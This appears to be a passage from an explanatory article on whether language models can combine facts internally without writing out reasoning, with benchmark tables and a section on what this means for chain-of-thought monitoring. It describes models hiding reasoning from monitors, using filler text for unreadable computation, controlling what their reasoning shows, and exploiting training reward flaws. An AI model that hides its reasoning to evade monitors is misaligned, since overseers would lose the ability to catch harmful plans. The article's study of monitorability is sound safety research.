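| Model | Two-hop | Two-hop with filler | Three-hop | Three-hop with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
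| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Always giving the most common answer would have scored under 5%. GPT-4, a much older model, reached only 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop ones, so the ability has grown considerably, though not with every release. Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. On four-hop questions, all the models were at or near chance.

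Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the tester started each reply for it and marked the answer wrong if the model returned any reasoning. Hidden reasoning might still have raised its scores, but it should also have helped with the four-hop questions, which Gemini failed.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from needing one fact to find the next. Gemini 3 Pro was right 91.5% of the time when asked to add an element's atomic number to the age at which someone died. That task also takes two facts, but the model can look them up in parallel.

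None of these tests repeats the original experiment on a newer model. They show that larger models can combine facts from pretraining, but a larger model might still have equal losses after learning about Russ and Hay in fine-tuning. In the main experiment, GPT-4o did no better than the smaller models on such facts. Karmim and colleagues also found no improvement between GPT-2 models of 124 million and 774 million parameters, although that range is far too small to support conclusions about current systems.

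### What it means for oversight

Whether models can reason without writing matters for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading their chains of thought. If a model couldn't combine even two facts internally, it would presumably have to write out any complicated plan to cause harm, and a monitor could catch it. Balesni and colleagues warn in their revision that it would be misleading to take this reassurance from the equal losses alone, because models succeed in other settings.

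The reassuring view requires claim (c) to be false, meaning that no realistic training or prompting would let the model combine the facts it needs. Equal losses are too weak to show this. The experiment tested claim (a), which is about the answers two models gave after one kind of training. The semi-synthetic experiment then produced a positive loss gap in one of those models.

Two-hop trivia may also be a poor stand-in for dangerous reasoning. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model working out how to exploit a flaw in its training reward. Most of the facts it needs might be in its prompt, or so prominent in its training that it connects them easily. A model's failure to link Russ to Showing would then understate the risk. Success at trivia doesn't show that a model can plan in secret either, since a harmful plan may need many more than two or three steps. Balesni and colleagues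 recommend testing oversight directly, by having a model attempt harmful tasks while another model reads its chain of thought.

Filler text that counted from 1 to 300 nearly doubled Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions, though a monitor reading the count would learn nothing about Tesla or atomic numbers. A model can evidently use the extra computation that comes with producing or reading text even when the text is unrelated to the problem.

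Evidence suggests that AI systems are getting harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute had examined this prospect earlier in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts.

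Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If so, the failure of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 to reason this way is a poor guide to what a newer model has to write down. According to the institute, no other way of monitoring models can yet fully replace reading their visible reasoning.
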